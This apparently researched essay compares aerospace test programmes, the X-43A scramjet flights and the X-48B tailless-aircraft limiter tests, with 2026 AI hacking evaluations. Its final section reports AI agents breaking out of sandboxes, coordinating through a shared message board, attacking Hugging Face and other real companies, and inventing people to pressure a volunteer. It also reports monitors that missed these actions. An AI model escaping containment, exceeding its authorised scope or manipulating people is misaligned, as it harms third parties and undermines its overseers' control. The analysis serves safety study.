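### Protecting people outside the test

The experiment on 2 June failed completely, but the arrangements for protecting outsiders worked. The B-52 released the booster over a Navy test range off Point Mugu, where a runaway rocket would come down in the sea. The flight also had to avoid the airliners that arrive in Los Angeles from across the Pacific every hour. The Federal Aviation Administration gave the project a fixed launch window, and NASA would have had to cancel the flight if the B-52 had missed it.

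The second protection was flight termination, the deliberate destruction or grounding of a vehicle at risk of leaving its cleared area. Marshall and colleagues explain that an explosive charge blew a hole in the booster's motor case, releasing the pressure inside. The thrust fell to zero, so the rocket could no longer drive itself towards the edge of the range.

A vehicle still has to come down after its flight is terminated. The shock of the explosion knocked the X-43A off its adapter, and it kept transmitting for another 29 seconds, until about the time it hit the water. The booster had already burned without control for 35 seconds before the charge went off. Both vehicles stayed inside the range, but the explosive charge was useful because the sea below was empty, and it would have been poor protection over a town.

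The people closest to the rocket had less protection. The B-52 carried four people, and two F-18 chase aircraft carried two each. The F-18s flew 300 to 450 metres to either side of the bomber and about 300 metres below it. Jim Ross, a photographer in one of them, told Peebles that the failing booster briefly turned toward his aircraft before it spiralled down. He and the pilot wondered for a moment which way they would have to go. The other F-18 circled the tumbling rocket so that its camera operator could keep filming.

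The Navy also worried about what would happen after a successful flight. Paul Reukauf of Dryden recalled that the Navy made the project all but guarantee that the X-43A would sink in one piece, because otherwise a tank of hydrogen or silane might wash ashore and somebody might drill into it to see what was inside. The project had once considered recovering the aircraft on San Nicolas Island, off the California coast, but this raised environmental questions. Reukauf said it was much easier to bring the aircraft down far out to sea, away from shipping and people.

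### A repair that nearly stopped the programme

NASA took almost three years to fly again. Staff believed a second failure would end the project, so the expendable aircraft had become hard to replace, much as HiMAT had.

Engineers now removed about 1,540 kilograms of propellant from the booster, an option they had once rejected. This let them release the booster at its normal height and speed and still reach Mach 7. Merlin notes that they never test-fired the lighter motor on the ground. Only two boosters remained, and firing one in a test would have meant giving up the Mach 10 flight.

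Simulations suggested that the fins' drive mechanism might again be too weak, even in thinner air, so engineers also added a second electric motor to each of its three actuators. Peebles says this raised the torque from about 2,400 newton-metres to more than 4,000. The extra motors needed new electronics and twice the electric current, which caused a fault that the old system did not have.

During a low-temperature test, an actuator stopped responding. In flight, this would have frozen a fin and lost the mission. When engineers connected instruments to look for the cause, the problem vanished. They eventually traced it to electrical noise in the new circuits and added transistors to reduce the noise, but they never fully understood the problem. The work delayed the second flight by six months.

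The actuators worked on the second flight, and the team thought they had fixed the fault. In June 2004, during preparations for the third flight, two more circuit boards failed in the cold and a replacement locked up at room temperature. Some components had come from a different manufacturing batch, and small differences between the batches had brought the fault back. In August another failure burned out a control board. The team then realised that the second aircraft had flown with the same flaw and could have failed at any time. They had no money or time for a new design, so they chose components carefully, changed the tests and flew with the existing design.

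NASA's *Fin Actuator System (FAS) Redesign Implementation/Spares* (2005) attributed the problem to a poor understanding of how a circuit installed in a real system differs from an ideal one. The project had made a similar mistake with the booster when it relied on a model of the fins that left out how they behaved once installed.

Peebles considers the stronger actuators unnecessary, because once the booster was back on its normal flight path, the air never pushed hard enough on the fins to need the extra torque. But the team learned this only by flying. It had just lost a booster with a stalled rudder, and its simulations showed that the same thing could happen again, so strengthening the actuators was reasonable. It was less reasonable to treat the change as simple, as the project had also done with the low release in 2001.

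### Two flights in 2004

On 27 March 2004 the second booster delivered its X-43A after 93 seconds, very close to the planned conditions.

| At separation | Target | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 7.08 | 6.95 |
| Altitude (metres) | 28,630 | 28,670 |
| Dynamic pressure (kilopascals) | 51.0 | 49.0 |
| Angle of climb | 2.0° | 2.4° |
| Sideslip of the booster | 0° | 0.19° |

The scramjet burned for about 11 seconds and accelerated the aircraft to Mach 6.83. Marshall and colleagues report that the acceleration was very close to predictions and the pressures along the engine matched them very well. These results answered the question the wind tunnels had left open and showed that engineers could rely on their methods for converting results from contaminated tunnel air to real flight, at least for an engine of this size and speed.

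The flight also exposed an error in the predictions for separation, the part of the mission that engineers had studied most. The X-43A took longer than expected to reach the angle of attack needed for the engine test, probably because the engineers had miscalculated the forces that tilt its nose up or down. Their allowance for uncertainty was too narrow to cover the error, as it had been for the booster in 2001. This time the error did no harm, because the aircraft reached the correct angle just before the engine door opened.

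After the engine test, the X-43A performed more test manoeuvres during a long gliding descent. It was still under control when it sent its last signal from about 13 metres above the water, 818 kilometres from the launch point and beyond the Navy's range.

The third flight, on 16 November 2004, reached Mach 9.68. According to Peebles, the engine ran for 11 seconds and produced enough thrust to balance the drag, so the aircraft could hold its speed but had little power to spare. The shock tunnel would need more than 3,600 pulses to add up to 11 seconds, and Peebles says the engine run yielded far more data at high Mach numbers than the previous four decades of work.

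Each engine burned for only seconds, so neither flight showed that a scramjet could run long enough to carry an aircraft to a destination. Nobody could examine the engines for heat damage because they sank in the ocean.

### Longer burns and vehicles that return

The US Air Force's X-51A was meant to run a scramjet for minutes. Like the X-43A, it had no recovery system, and its programme manager told Peebles that one would have been too expensive and very hard to design. On its third flight, in August 2012, a faulty control fin caused the loss of the vehicle before the scramjet could start. On the fourth, in May 2013, the engine ran for more than three minutes and took the aircraft past Mach 5.

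In more recent tests, engineers have recovered the vehicle. In May 2025 the US Defense Department announced that Talon-A2, an uncrewed rocket plane built by Stratolaunch, had exceeded Mach 5 in December 2024 and again in March 2025. A carrier aircraft released it over the Pacific, and it landed itself on a runway at Vandenberg, on the Californian coast. Talon-A2 uses a rocket engine, so its flights don't extend the X-43A's results for scramjets. But engineers can inspect it after a hypersonic flight and use it again, which the X-43A's managers had decided to do without. A returning vehicle also has to leave the empty sea and fly towards land, where a failure could endanger people below.

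## The X-48: testing the software that keeps a tailless airliner from tumbling

The X-48B's danger came from its shape. It was a small flying model of a blended wing body, a tailless aircraft whose fuselage merges into its wings. Its top speed was 118 knots, while the X-43A reached nearly ten times the speed of sound. Boeing, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory began flying the X-48B in 2007, mainly to find out whether software could stop such an aircraft from going out of control.

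In 1988 Dennis Bushnell of NASA's Langley Research Center asked whether designers could still greatly improve the long-range airliner. A Boeing study cited in Larrimer's *Beyond Tube-and-Wing* (2020) found that airliners' aerodynamic efficiency had hardly changed from the Boeing 707 to the later wide-body jets. In spring 1989 Robert Liebeck of McDonnell Douglas, which later merged with Boeing, presented the blended wing body at a Langley workshop. The body of this aircraft produces lift as well as the wings, so it needs less surface for its size. According to Boeing's *X-48B Blended Wing Body Flight Control Demonstrator* (2009), the area exposed to the air is one-third smaller than on a conventional aircraft, which reduces drag.

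### What an aircraft loses with its tail

An ordinary airliner's tail resists rotation, an effect called damping. When the nose swings up, the tail swings down, meets the air at a steeper angle and produces lift that opposes the swing. The tail fin does the same when the nose swings sideways. A tail twice as far from the centre of gravity moves twice as fast and has twice the leverage, so it provides four times the damping. A blended wing body has only the rear edge of its wing and two winglets to provide damping. They sit much closer to the centre of gravity, so the aircraft has little natural damping in pitch or yaw.

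The shape can also make a stall worse. Vicroy's *Blended-Wing-Body Low-Speed Flight Dynamics* summarises wind-tunnel tests in which the outer wing began to stall before the rest of the aircraft. The outer wing lies behind the centre of gravity, so losing lift there pushes the nose up and takes the aircraft deeper into the stall. Extending the slats, panels along the wing's front edge, delayed the outer wing's stall and removed the effect.

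The simplest protection would be to keep the aircraft well below its stalling angle. Boeing noted that the B-2 bomber, a flying wing, has such a limit. For the blended wing body, Boeing wanted a limit beyond the stall, because an aircraft that can use all of its wing's lift can have a smaller and lighter wing. The software would therefore have to control the aircraft in an unstable region, right next to the region it was supposed to keep the aircraft out of.

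### Spins and tumbles in the wind tunnel

Vicroy's colleagues at Langley first released a model 84 centimetres across into a vertical wind tunnel. They found that it could both spin and tumble end over end. Both motions continued only with the controls set to drive them and the model's mass distributed in certain ways. Moving the controls the other way stopped the tumbles but did not give a satisfactory recovery from the spins.

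Boeing concluded that both motions were potentially unrecoverable. For tumbles, that goes further than Vicroy's results, but there were good reasons for caution. The model was only 1.1 percent of full size, so the crew could not ballast it to represent every loading they wanted to test, and its Reynolds number at the matching speed was only about a thousandth of the full-size aircraft's. Even if a tumble needs control inputs that drive it, a pilot or a computer could apply them by mistake. On the F-15 model, an automatic roll correction had helped cause a loss of control.

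The same tests produced an emergency parachute for the X-48B. Parachutes on the wingtips stopped spins very well but tended to catch on the wings and winglets in a tumble. The crew settled on a small parachute with a short line, attached to a rigid boom behind the rear of the body. The boom gave the parachute more leverage, so the parachute could be smaller, and the short line kept it clear of the engines as the aircraft turned over.

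### Testing the barrier

NASA deliberately put the F-15 model into spins to measure them and find the control inputs that would stop them. A fighter pilot who enters a spin in combat can use that knowledge, but it would be much less useful for an airliner that might have no reliable way out of a spin. Boeing and NASA therefore set out to show that the X-48B would not spin or tumble in the first place, and mainly tested the software meant to prevent both.

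That barrier was a departure limiter, software that keeps the aircraft from getting too close to a departure. The F-15's stall inhibitor had discouraged pilots from reaching high angles of attack but let them override it. The X-48B's limiters had to keep the aircraft flyable even when the pilot tried to exceed the limits.

Tests of a limiter are harder to interpret than spin tests, in which engineers can measure the spin. When a limiter works, the aircraft stays under control, so engineers have no departure to measure and must judge how many such results would be enough to trust the limiter.

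The project still needed an uncrewed aircraft, because a limiter that failed during the test could leave a pilot in a spin or tumble. The aircraft also had to be small. NASA had earlier planned a 14-percent-scale version, the X-48A, but abandoned it.

### A small airliner that moves quickly

Cranfield Aerospace, a British company, built two 8.5-percent-scale aircraft for Boeing. The first went into a wind tunnel and the second flew. It had a 6.2-metre wingspan and weighed up to 237 kilograms. Three small jet engines sat above the rear of the body, and 20 separately driven control surfaces lined the wing and winglets. The landing gear used shock absorbers and brakes from mountain bikes.

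Under dynamic scaling, a model of this size turns 1/√0.085, or about 3.4, times as fast as the full-size aircraft. The X-48B's chief engineer, Norman Princen, told the journalist Mraz that the factor was about three. A movement that takes the airliner five seconds takes the model about a second and a half. A remote pilot who needs half a second to react is therefore as late as an airline pilot who waits 1.7 seconds. The model's actuators must also be faster, moving a control surface at about 103 degrees a second if the airliner's moves at 30.

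The X-48 carried its control computer on board, which avoided the radio delay that had affected corrections on the F-15 model. The control software ran 200 times a second, equivalent to about 58 times a second on the full-size aircraft. The pilot still sent commands by radio from a trailer.

Weight was a constant problem. A 237-kilogram model represents an aircraft of about 386 tonnes in air of the same density, but small engines and actuators are heavy for their size. Princen's team went through five versions of the design to remove weight. Langley's engineers left the wings unpainted on a 5-percent-scale model for wind-tunnel flights, because each extra 28 grams at the wingtips meant adding about 900 grams elsewhere to restore the balance.

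The X-48B took off from a runway and landed on its own wheels, so it did not need a B-52 or a recovery helicopter. *X-48B Flight-Test Progress Overview* (Risch, Cosentino and colleagues) lists a crewed T-34 chase aircraft on 28 of the first 39 flights, so most tests still put people in the air nearby. The flights stayed inside a cleared block of airspace no more than about 10 kilometres across. A map in the trailer showed where the aircraft would come down if its parachute opened at that moment.

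A range safety officer in the trailer could end the flight by either of two radio routes. The command cut off the fuel, released a small parachute and moved the control surfaces to increase drag. A main parachute and three airbags then gave the aircraft a reasonable chance of surviving the landing. A small explosive charge was supposed to cut the parachute free on touchdown so the wind would not drag the aircraft, as it had the F-15 model.

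### The flights

NASA's *X-48B BWB Team Completes Phase 1 Test Flights* divides the X-48B's first 80 flights into three groups. Vicroy's *X-48B Blended Wing Body Ground to Flight Correlation Update* (2011) gives the final total as 92 flights.

| Tests | Flights |
|---|---|
| X-48B: widening the flight envelope | 20 |
| X-48B: stalls, engine failures and measurements of the controls | 52 |
| X-48B: attempts to defeat the limiters | 8 |
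| X-48B: later flights | 12 |
| X-48C | 30 |
| Total | 122 |

The first group of flights ran from July 2007 to July 2008. Pilots began with gentle manoeuvres in nearly level flight, then gradually increased the speed, angle of attack and sideslip. Technicians had to bolt the slats either extended or retracted before takeoff, so the team went through this process once for each position. It treated the first flight with retracted slats, the 12th overall, like the first flight of a new aircraft.

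The X-48B closely matched its simulator in normal flight, and pilots rated the manoeuvres satisfactory. The ratings are weak evidence about how a full-size aircraft would feel to fly. Risch and colleagues explained that pilots were comparing the aircraft with what they had practised on the simulator, and that no systematic standard existed for rating the handling of remotely piloted vehicles. Boeing compared the pilots' camera view to looking through a soda straw. Pilots also could not feel the aircraft slow down, so they could easily brake too hard, release and brake again.

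More worryingly, Boeing learned from these flights that a smooth flight was not enough to show that the software was correct. The control system compensated for problems so well that it had hidden some faults in its own control laws while the slats were extended. One fault was in how the software switched from the average of two sideslip sensors to a single sensor. Boeing also found that the pitch and yaw limiters on the aircraft differed from those in the simulator.

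### Stalls and engine failures

Aviation Week's *Boeing/NASA X-48B successfully stalled and recovered* dates the first stall to 4 September 2008, when the aircraft went 2 degrees past the angle of greatest lift and recovered without difficulty. According to Risch and colleagues, the pilots worked up to the stall by descending with the engines idling, which the team considered the least risky way to start, and raising the angle of attack one degree at a time. At each step the pilot checked the controls and then lowered the nose to make sure the aircraft would recover.

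Just below the predicted stalling angle, the nose bobbed up and down continually. At a slightly higher angle the bobbing stopped, and one wing dropped without a command from the pilot. When pilots tried to hold the wing up with roll control, it dropped a little later but more abruptly. Easing the stick forward worked better. With the slats extended, three pilots reached this point six times in three flights and recovered every time. With the slats retracted, which one pilot compared to balancing on the head of a pin, the aircraft reached it twice by the end of 2008 and recovered both times.

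Boeing and NASA then prepared to repeat the high-angle tests with new software. According to Aviation Week's *X-48B Flight Tests Push Toward Stall With Revised Software*, the software was meant to deal with unexpected oscillations during the stalls. The X-48B eventually reached an angle of attack of 24 degrees with the slats extended and 14 degrees with them retracted. Vicroy reported that the aircraft remained controllable up to 3 degrees beyond the angle of greatest lift.

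These flights also helped to resolve a discrepancy between different wind tunnels' measurements of the force that tilts the nose up or down. Langley had mounted one model on a post that hardly affected measurements of conventional aircraft. A blended wing body gets much of its lift from its body, so the post disturbed the results far more, and a thinner support gave noticeably different values. Measurements from the first 50 flights did not have this problem. However, Langley had already predicted the X-48B's stall limits well by flying a 5-percent-scale model on a slack cable inside a wind tunnel, so the cheaper test seems to have been good enough for that purpose.

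A blended wing body has little control over sideways swings of the nose, which makes an engine failure difficult to handle. In the wind-tunnel flights, the rudder commands reached their limits more often as the model slowed. Pilots simulated failures on the X-48B by reducing an engine to idle, which left it with less than a tenth of its full thrust. In the first phase they did this with each engine in turn, then with the centre and left engines together, and judged the response satisfactory. These tests took place in easy flight conditions. The second group of flights included further engine-out tests.

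### Trying to defeat the limiters

The project called the last eight flights of the first phase, which ended on 19 March 2010, "departure limiter assaults". The remote pilot exceeded the set limits for angle of attack, sideslip and acceleration to see whether the computer could keep the aircraft steady. The team flew four of the flights with the slats extended and four with them retracted.

NASA said the flights validated the limiters and gave the team confidence that engineers could develop a safe control system for such an aircraft. Vicroy called the assaults "highly successful". Because the pilots were trying to defeat the limiters, the results are good evidence that the limiters worked against the kinds of attack they tried. Normal flights would have provided much weaker evidence.

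Eight flights are too few to show that a departure would be very rare. A limiter that failed on three flights in ten would have about a 6 percent chance of completing eight flights without a failure. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, since a pilot can make several attempts in one flight. But it also assumes that failures happen at random, whereas software is more likely to fail in a particular combination of conditions. Repeating the same attempts will not find a combination that nobody has thought of.

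The tests also depended on working sensors and a working computer. The X-48B had a "single-string" control system, without the duplicate channels that had made HiMAT so complicated. Vicroy's chart of the flight programme marks a dropout of the unit that measured the aircraft's motion. An airliner would need limiters that keep working after such a failure, which the X-48B was not equipped to demonstrate.

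### The X-48C

Cranfield's second aircraft later became the X-48C, a version designed to be quieter. Carey's *Boeing, NASA Complete X-48C Blended Wing Body Flights* reports that it had two larger engines instead of three. The rear deck extended about 60 centimetres further back, and the winglets moved inwards beside the engines. These changes affected how the aircraft handled, so the team had to change its control software.

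The X-48C flew 30 times between August 2012 and April 2013. Liebeck, by then Boeing's manager for the blended wing body, said the two versions had shown that such an aircraft could be controlled as effectively as a conventional one at low speed, including during takeoff and landing. The flights support this claim about basic control, but they are less convincing as a comparison of safety, since conventional airliners have a record of millions of full-size flights.

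### What the small aircraft could not show

The X-48B's top speed scales up to about 405 knots for the full-size aircraft, but the model itself flew at only about Mach 0.18. An airliner at 405 knots near sea level would fly at about Mach 0.6, where air compression matters much more. Vicroy listed behaviour near the speed of sound as an area where engineers had only wind-tunnel data. The X-48B's Reynolds number was also only about 2.5 percent of the full-size aircraft's, so its exact stalling angles may not apply to an airliner.

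The same list included spins and tumbles. Because the flight team concentrated on preventing departures, engineers still had no flight data on what would happen if the limiter failed. They had measured the forces on models at extreme angles and rotation rates, but Vicroy wrote that researchers were still studying whether these measurements were enough to simulate spins and tumbles accurately.

The X-48B model had no pressurised cabin, so engineers could learn little from it about an airliner's structure. A round fuselage holds pressure efficiently because its skin stretches evenly, like the wall of a pipe. The wide, flat cabin of a blended wing body tends to bulge, and strengthening it adds weight. NASA had identified the cabin as one of the design's two main challenges, along with low-speed control.

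Testing small actuators also could not show that large ones would work. For an aircraft n times the model's size, the air's force on a control surface scales with n³, its leverage about the hinge with n, and the surface's turning rate with 1/√n. The power needed to move the surface therefore scales with n³·⁵, so a full-size surface needs about 5,600 times as much power as the X-48B's in air of the same density. Boeing had warned that large, fast-moving control surfaces would need a lot of power. Engineers measured the forces at the hinges in the wind tunnel. Those measurements can help them specify full-size actuators, but they would still have to build and test the actuators.

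### A full-size aircraft takes shape

In 2013 Boeing and NASA hoped to follow the X-48 with a larger demonstrator that could fly near the speed of sound. JetZero, a Californian company founded in 2020, is now the closest to flying a full-size blended wing body. Ya Libnan's *In Mojave Desert, startup JetZero builds novel plane to take on Airbus* (2026), a republished Reuters story, reports that the US Air Force chose JetZero in 2023 for a four-year, $235 million effort to build one. Scaled Composites, a Northrop Grumman subsidiary, is building the aircraft, called Jet1, in the Mojave Desert.

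Jet1 had not flown by late 2026. JetZero aims to fly it for the first time in the last quarter of 2027, with pilots on board (Ryan 2026, *JetZero Adds $100 Million To Push All-Wing Demonstrator Toward Flight*). Aviation Week's *JetZero Reveals Revised BWB Design As Demonstrator Takes Shape* reported design changes in June 2026, and work to upgrade Jet1's engines was starting by September. In October, JetZero won $5.3 million from the Federal Aviation Administration to fit Jet1 with instruments for measuring airflow (Comoglio 2026, *JetZero Wins $5.3M FAA CLEEN IV Award for Jet1 Demonstrator*).

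JetZero first flew its own small uncrewed aircraft, called Pathfinder. JetZero's *Progress* reports more than 30 flights across five generations of Pathfinder and says the most recent ones validated Jet1's shape and control laws. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Tests Subscale Model of Blended-Wing Body Jet* described one Pathfinder as about one-eighth the size of the full-scale aircraft, with a 7-metre wingspan. The Air Force was using data from that Pathfinder's flights to revise the larger aircraft's software and final shape.

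The link to the X-48 is less specific. JetZero's chief executive, Tom O'Leary, told Reuters that the company was drawing on "30-plus years of NASA research", but did not name a result from the X-48 flights. JetZero could not simply reuse the X-48B's limits on angle of attack, because they depend on the aircraft's exact shape. Pathfinder's dimensions imply a full-size wingspan of about 56 metres, while the X-48B represented an aircraft 73 metres across. JetZero could more easily reuse the X-48's methods and its general finding that software can control such an aircraft near the stall.

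Jet1 should provide the full-size measurements of lift and drag that the X-48 could not. JetZero plans to use the design for a 250-passenger airliner, the Z4, and says it could use as much as 50% less fuel than conventional aircraft of similar capacity. Bjorn Fehrm, an engineer and analyst at Leeham News, told Reuters that the savings from the shape remained unproven and that the design suited military aircraft better than airliners. JetZero will have to address the cabin problem later, because only Jet1's cockpit will be pressurised and fuel tanks will fill the space intended for passengers.

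## AI hacking tests that reached real systems in 2026

NASA engineers turned off the F-15 model's stall inhibitor to see what the model would do without it. AI developers do much the same in capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, often with its usual safeguards reduced. In July and August 2026, four organisations disclosed that AI systems had acted against real people or companies during tests of the systems' hacking skills. The organisations were OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Meta; and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI.

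### How a hacking test works

The usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge, which human security experts also use for training. Testers hide secret information, called the flag, on a computer, and the AI model has to break in and find it. The model works as an agent, which means it runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step without waiting for a person. In a larger test, called a cyber range, the agent has to work its way through a simulated network.

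Public versions of these models have filters that block dangerous hacking work. With the filters on, testers couldn't tell whether a model had failed because it lacked the skill or because a filter had stopped it, and they need to know this to decide what safeguards the public version should have. So they turn the filters off. Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that doing this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

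Testers contain an AI agent in a sandbox, a test environment isolated by software and network restrictions. The network restrictions normally keep the agent off the internet. It attacks stand-ins, such as the computers of an invented company, and any passwords it finds should not work outside the exercise. Anthropic also ran its tests on separate machines with no access to customer data. Testers need to watch the agent and be able to stop it, as the Navy's range controllers watched and stopped the X-43A's booster.

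Sealing the network completely makes a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, argued in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some tests need controlled internet access for this reason. It also explained that monitoring is difficult because a new model typically goes through thousands of runs in two or three days, and because ordinary security software flags most of the agent's actions, since the agent is supposed to be hacking.

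### How the agents got online

| Tests | Internet access the testers intended | How agents got online | First disclosed by the tester or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | None, apart from software packages | They broke through the isolation | 21 July |
| Anthropic's, with Irregular | None | Somebody had left a connection open | 30 July |
| AISI's own | Open access | AISI gave them a connection | 4 August |
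| Meta's, with Irregular | None | Somebody had left a connection open | 5 or 6 August |

Nobody had asked these agents to escape, so the summer's incidents resembled an accidental departure from controlled flight. In a test Anthropic had reported in April, Claude Mythos Preview did have instructions to try to get out of its sandbox, which made that test more like NASA's deliberate spins of the F-15 model.

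### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without a direct internet connection. It could install software only through an internal service, which fetched the packages from the internet.

Agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for help with the test. The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used a few accounts at other services and took control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according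 to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security team stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alarm on OpenAI's network went off on 19 July. On 20 July, 12 days after the agents reached the internet, OpenAI's staff matched stolen passwords and keys with ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

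*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report describe earlier warnings that OpenAI had missed. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet and one agent using the package service as a message board, where agents from separate runs could exchange notes. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but those on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the package service and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again within about a day.

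Before DAST-1's wing broke up, engineers on the ground had also received data that might have saved the aircraft, but they had only minutes to interpret the data, while OpenAI had six weeks.

The company stopped ExploitGym, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, which it had never meant to release. It is now putting high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network limits. Automatic monitors scan models' written reasoning as they work. If a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule they would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, since the activity they had traced was real.

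OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with hindsight from this break-in, so this is weak evidence about how well the monitors would catch a different incident. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold.

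METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, examined about 1,300 records of agents' work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the safeguards or the extent of the damage, so outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of those, although the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check the main findings.

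### Anthropic, Meta and a shared tester

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, all in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

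The three incidents took place in six runs, and in each incident Claude broke into a different organisation's systems. In the incident with the most serious impact, Irregular's invented company shared its name with a real website, and Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

The earliest of these runs took place in April, and nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic informed Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected anything.

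Anthropic (2026) later reported a fourth incident, from January, that the search had missed. Its staff found the incident in August while gathering records for METR to review. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It has since introduced monitors that can block an agent while it is working, and has set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without hacking safeguards.

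Meta's incident involved its Muse Spark 1.1 model. In a statement quoted in Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, Meta said that Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access and that the model had then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a source who said the model also changed the hacked company's internal systems. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026), who wrote to Meta about the incident, dated Meta's disclosure to 5 August, while Fortune (2026) reported that the news first came out on Thursday, 6 August.

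OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the internet in Irregular's tests, separately from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular investigated and found that the name clash had affected several customers. Its engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to a real company, but they had missed this little-known website. Irregular disabled the test before Anthropic's announcement. It now plans to recheck names before every run, because someone can register a new website at any time.

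Irregular attributed the problem to a single test scenario, but according to Anthropic, each of the first three incidents arose in a different scenario. All three involved the open connection, and the unlucky name explains only one of them.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI had connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The sandbox only had to keep the agents away from AISI's other systems, and it did. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

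In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut down every run within an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the test itself while it ran. AISI is now adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and will require staff to justify internet access each time. It also worked with GitHub, where the agents had been active, to remove what they had left there.

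### Misconfiguration or capability

Irregular believes better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind. Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it said its three cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's four cases as a supply-chain problem, because one company had built all the environments.

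The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* gives a different explanation for both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, which is that a model keeps pursuing its goal after its own reasoning has flagged a problem. If agents search for any path to their goal, every gap in the isolation matters, including those no engineer has found. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot".

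Misconfiguration best explains the Irregular cases. Anthropic still believes they would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Models from three developers went wrong in Irregular's environments, which also points to the environments rather than to one company's training. But an open connection was seldom enough by itself. Irregular says fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced runs went wrong, and in several of those, Claude had been unable to reach its assigned target. In the January incident, the model broke into other systems after it was unable to abandon the task.

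Such a low rate makes the fault hard to find through trial runs. If 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, a rehearsal of 1,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. Engineers would do better to check the connection directly, which Anthropic says it and Irregular should have done.

Anthropic later withdrew its July explanation, which had relied too much on the models' written statements that the systems they attacked were simulated. It now also considers the models reckless. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of that run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions would have helped. Adding clues was less effective with Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence that it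 was on the real internet was unambiguous.

The OpenAI case is the strongest evidence for the second explanation. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. When engineers closed the known routes, the agents quickly found others. The agents also had a reason to keep looking, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was almost 50 times as likely to come up as any other task.

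Even so, ordinary engineering would have helped. Many sandboxes used the same password for the package service, and the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A hundredfold cut would still leave about 7 of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and all the agents can use a discovery that one of them posts on a shared message board.

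Neither explanation fully fits the AISI case, since there was no barrier to the internet for an engineer to misconfigure or an agent to defeat. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) classes it as a failure of authorisation and warns against confusing it with a sandbox escape. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* attributes it to giving agents internet access while relying on written instructions to contain them. This criticism is fair, and AISI had not even told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits, but agents overstepped those limits in other runs where they had everything they needed.

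The AISI runs also suggest that hacking skill is only part of the problem. With the same kind of access, Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The true difference may be smaller, because the runs were not independent: some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a simulated copy of one of its own incidents, where Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Training can apparently reduce the behaviour, but 30 percent is still far too high for testers to rely on a model's restraint.

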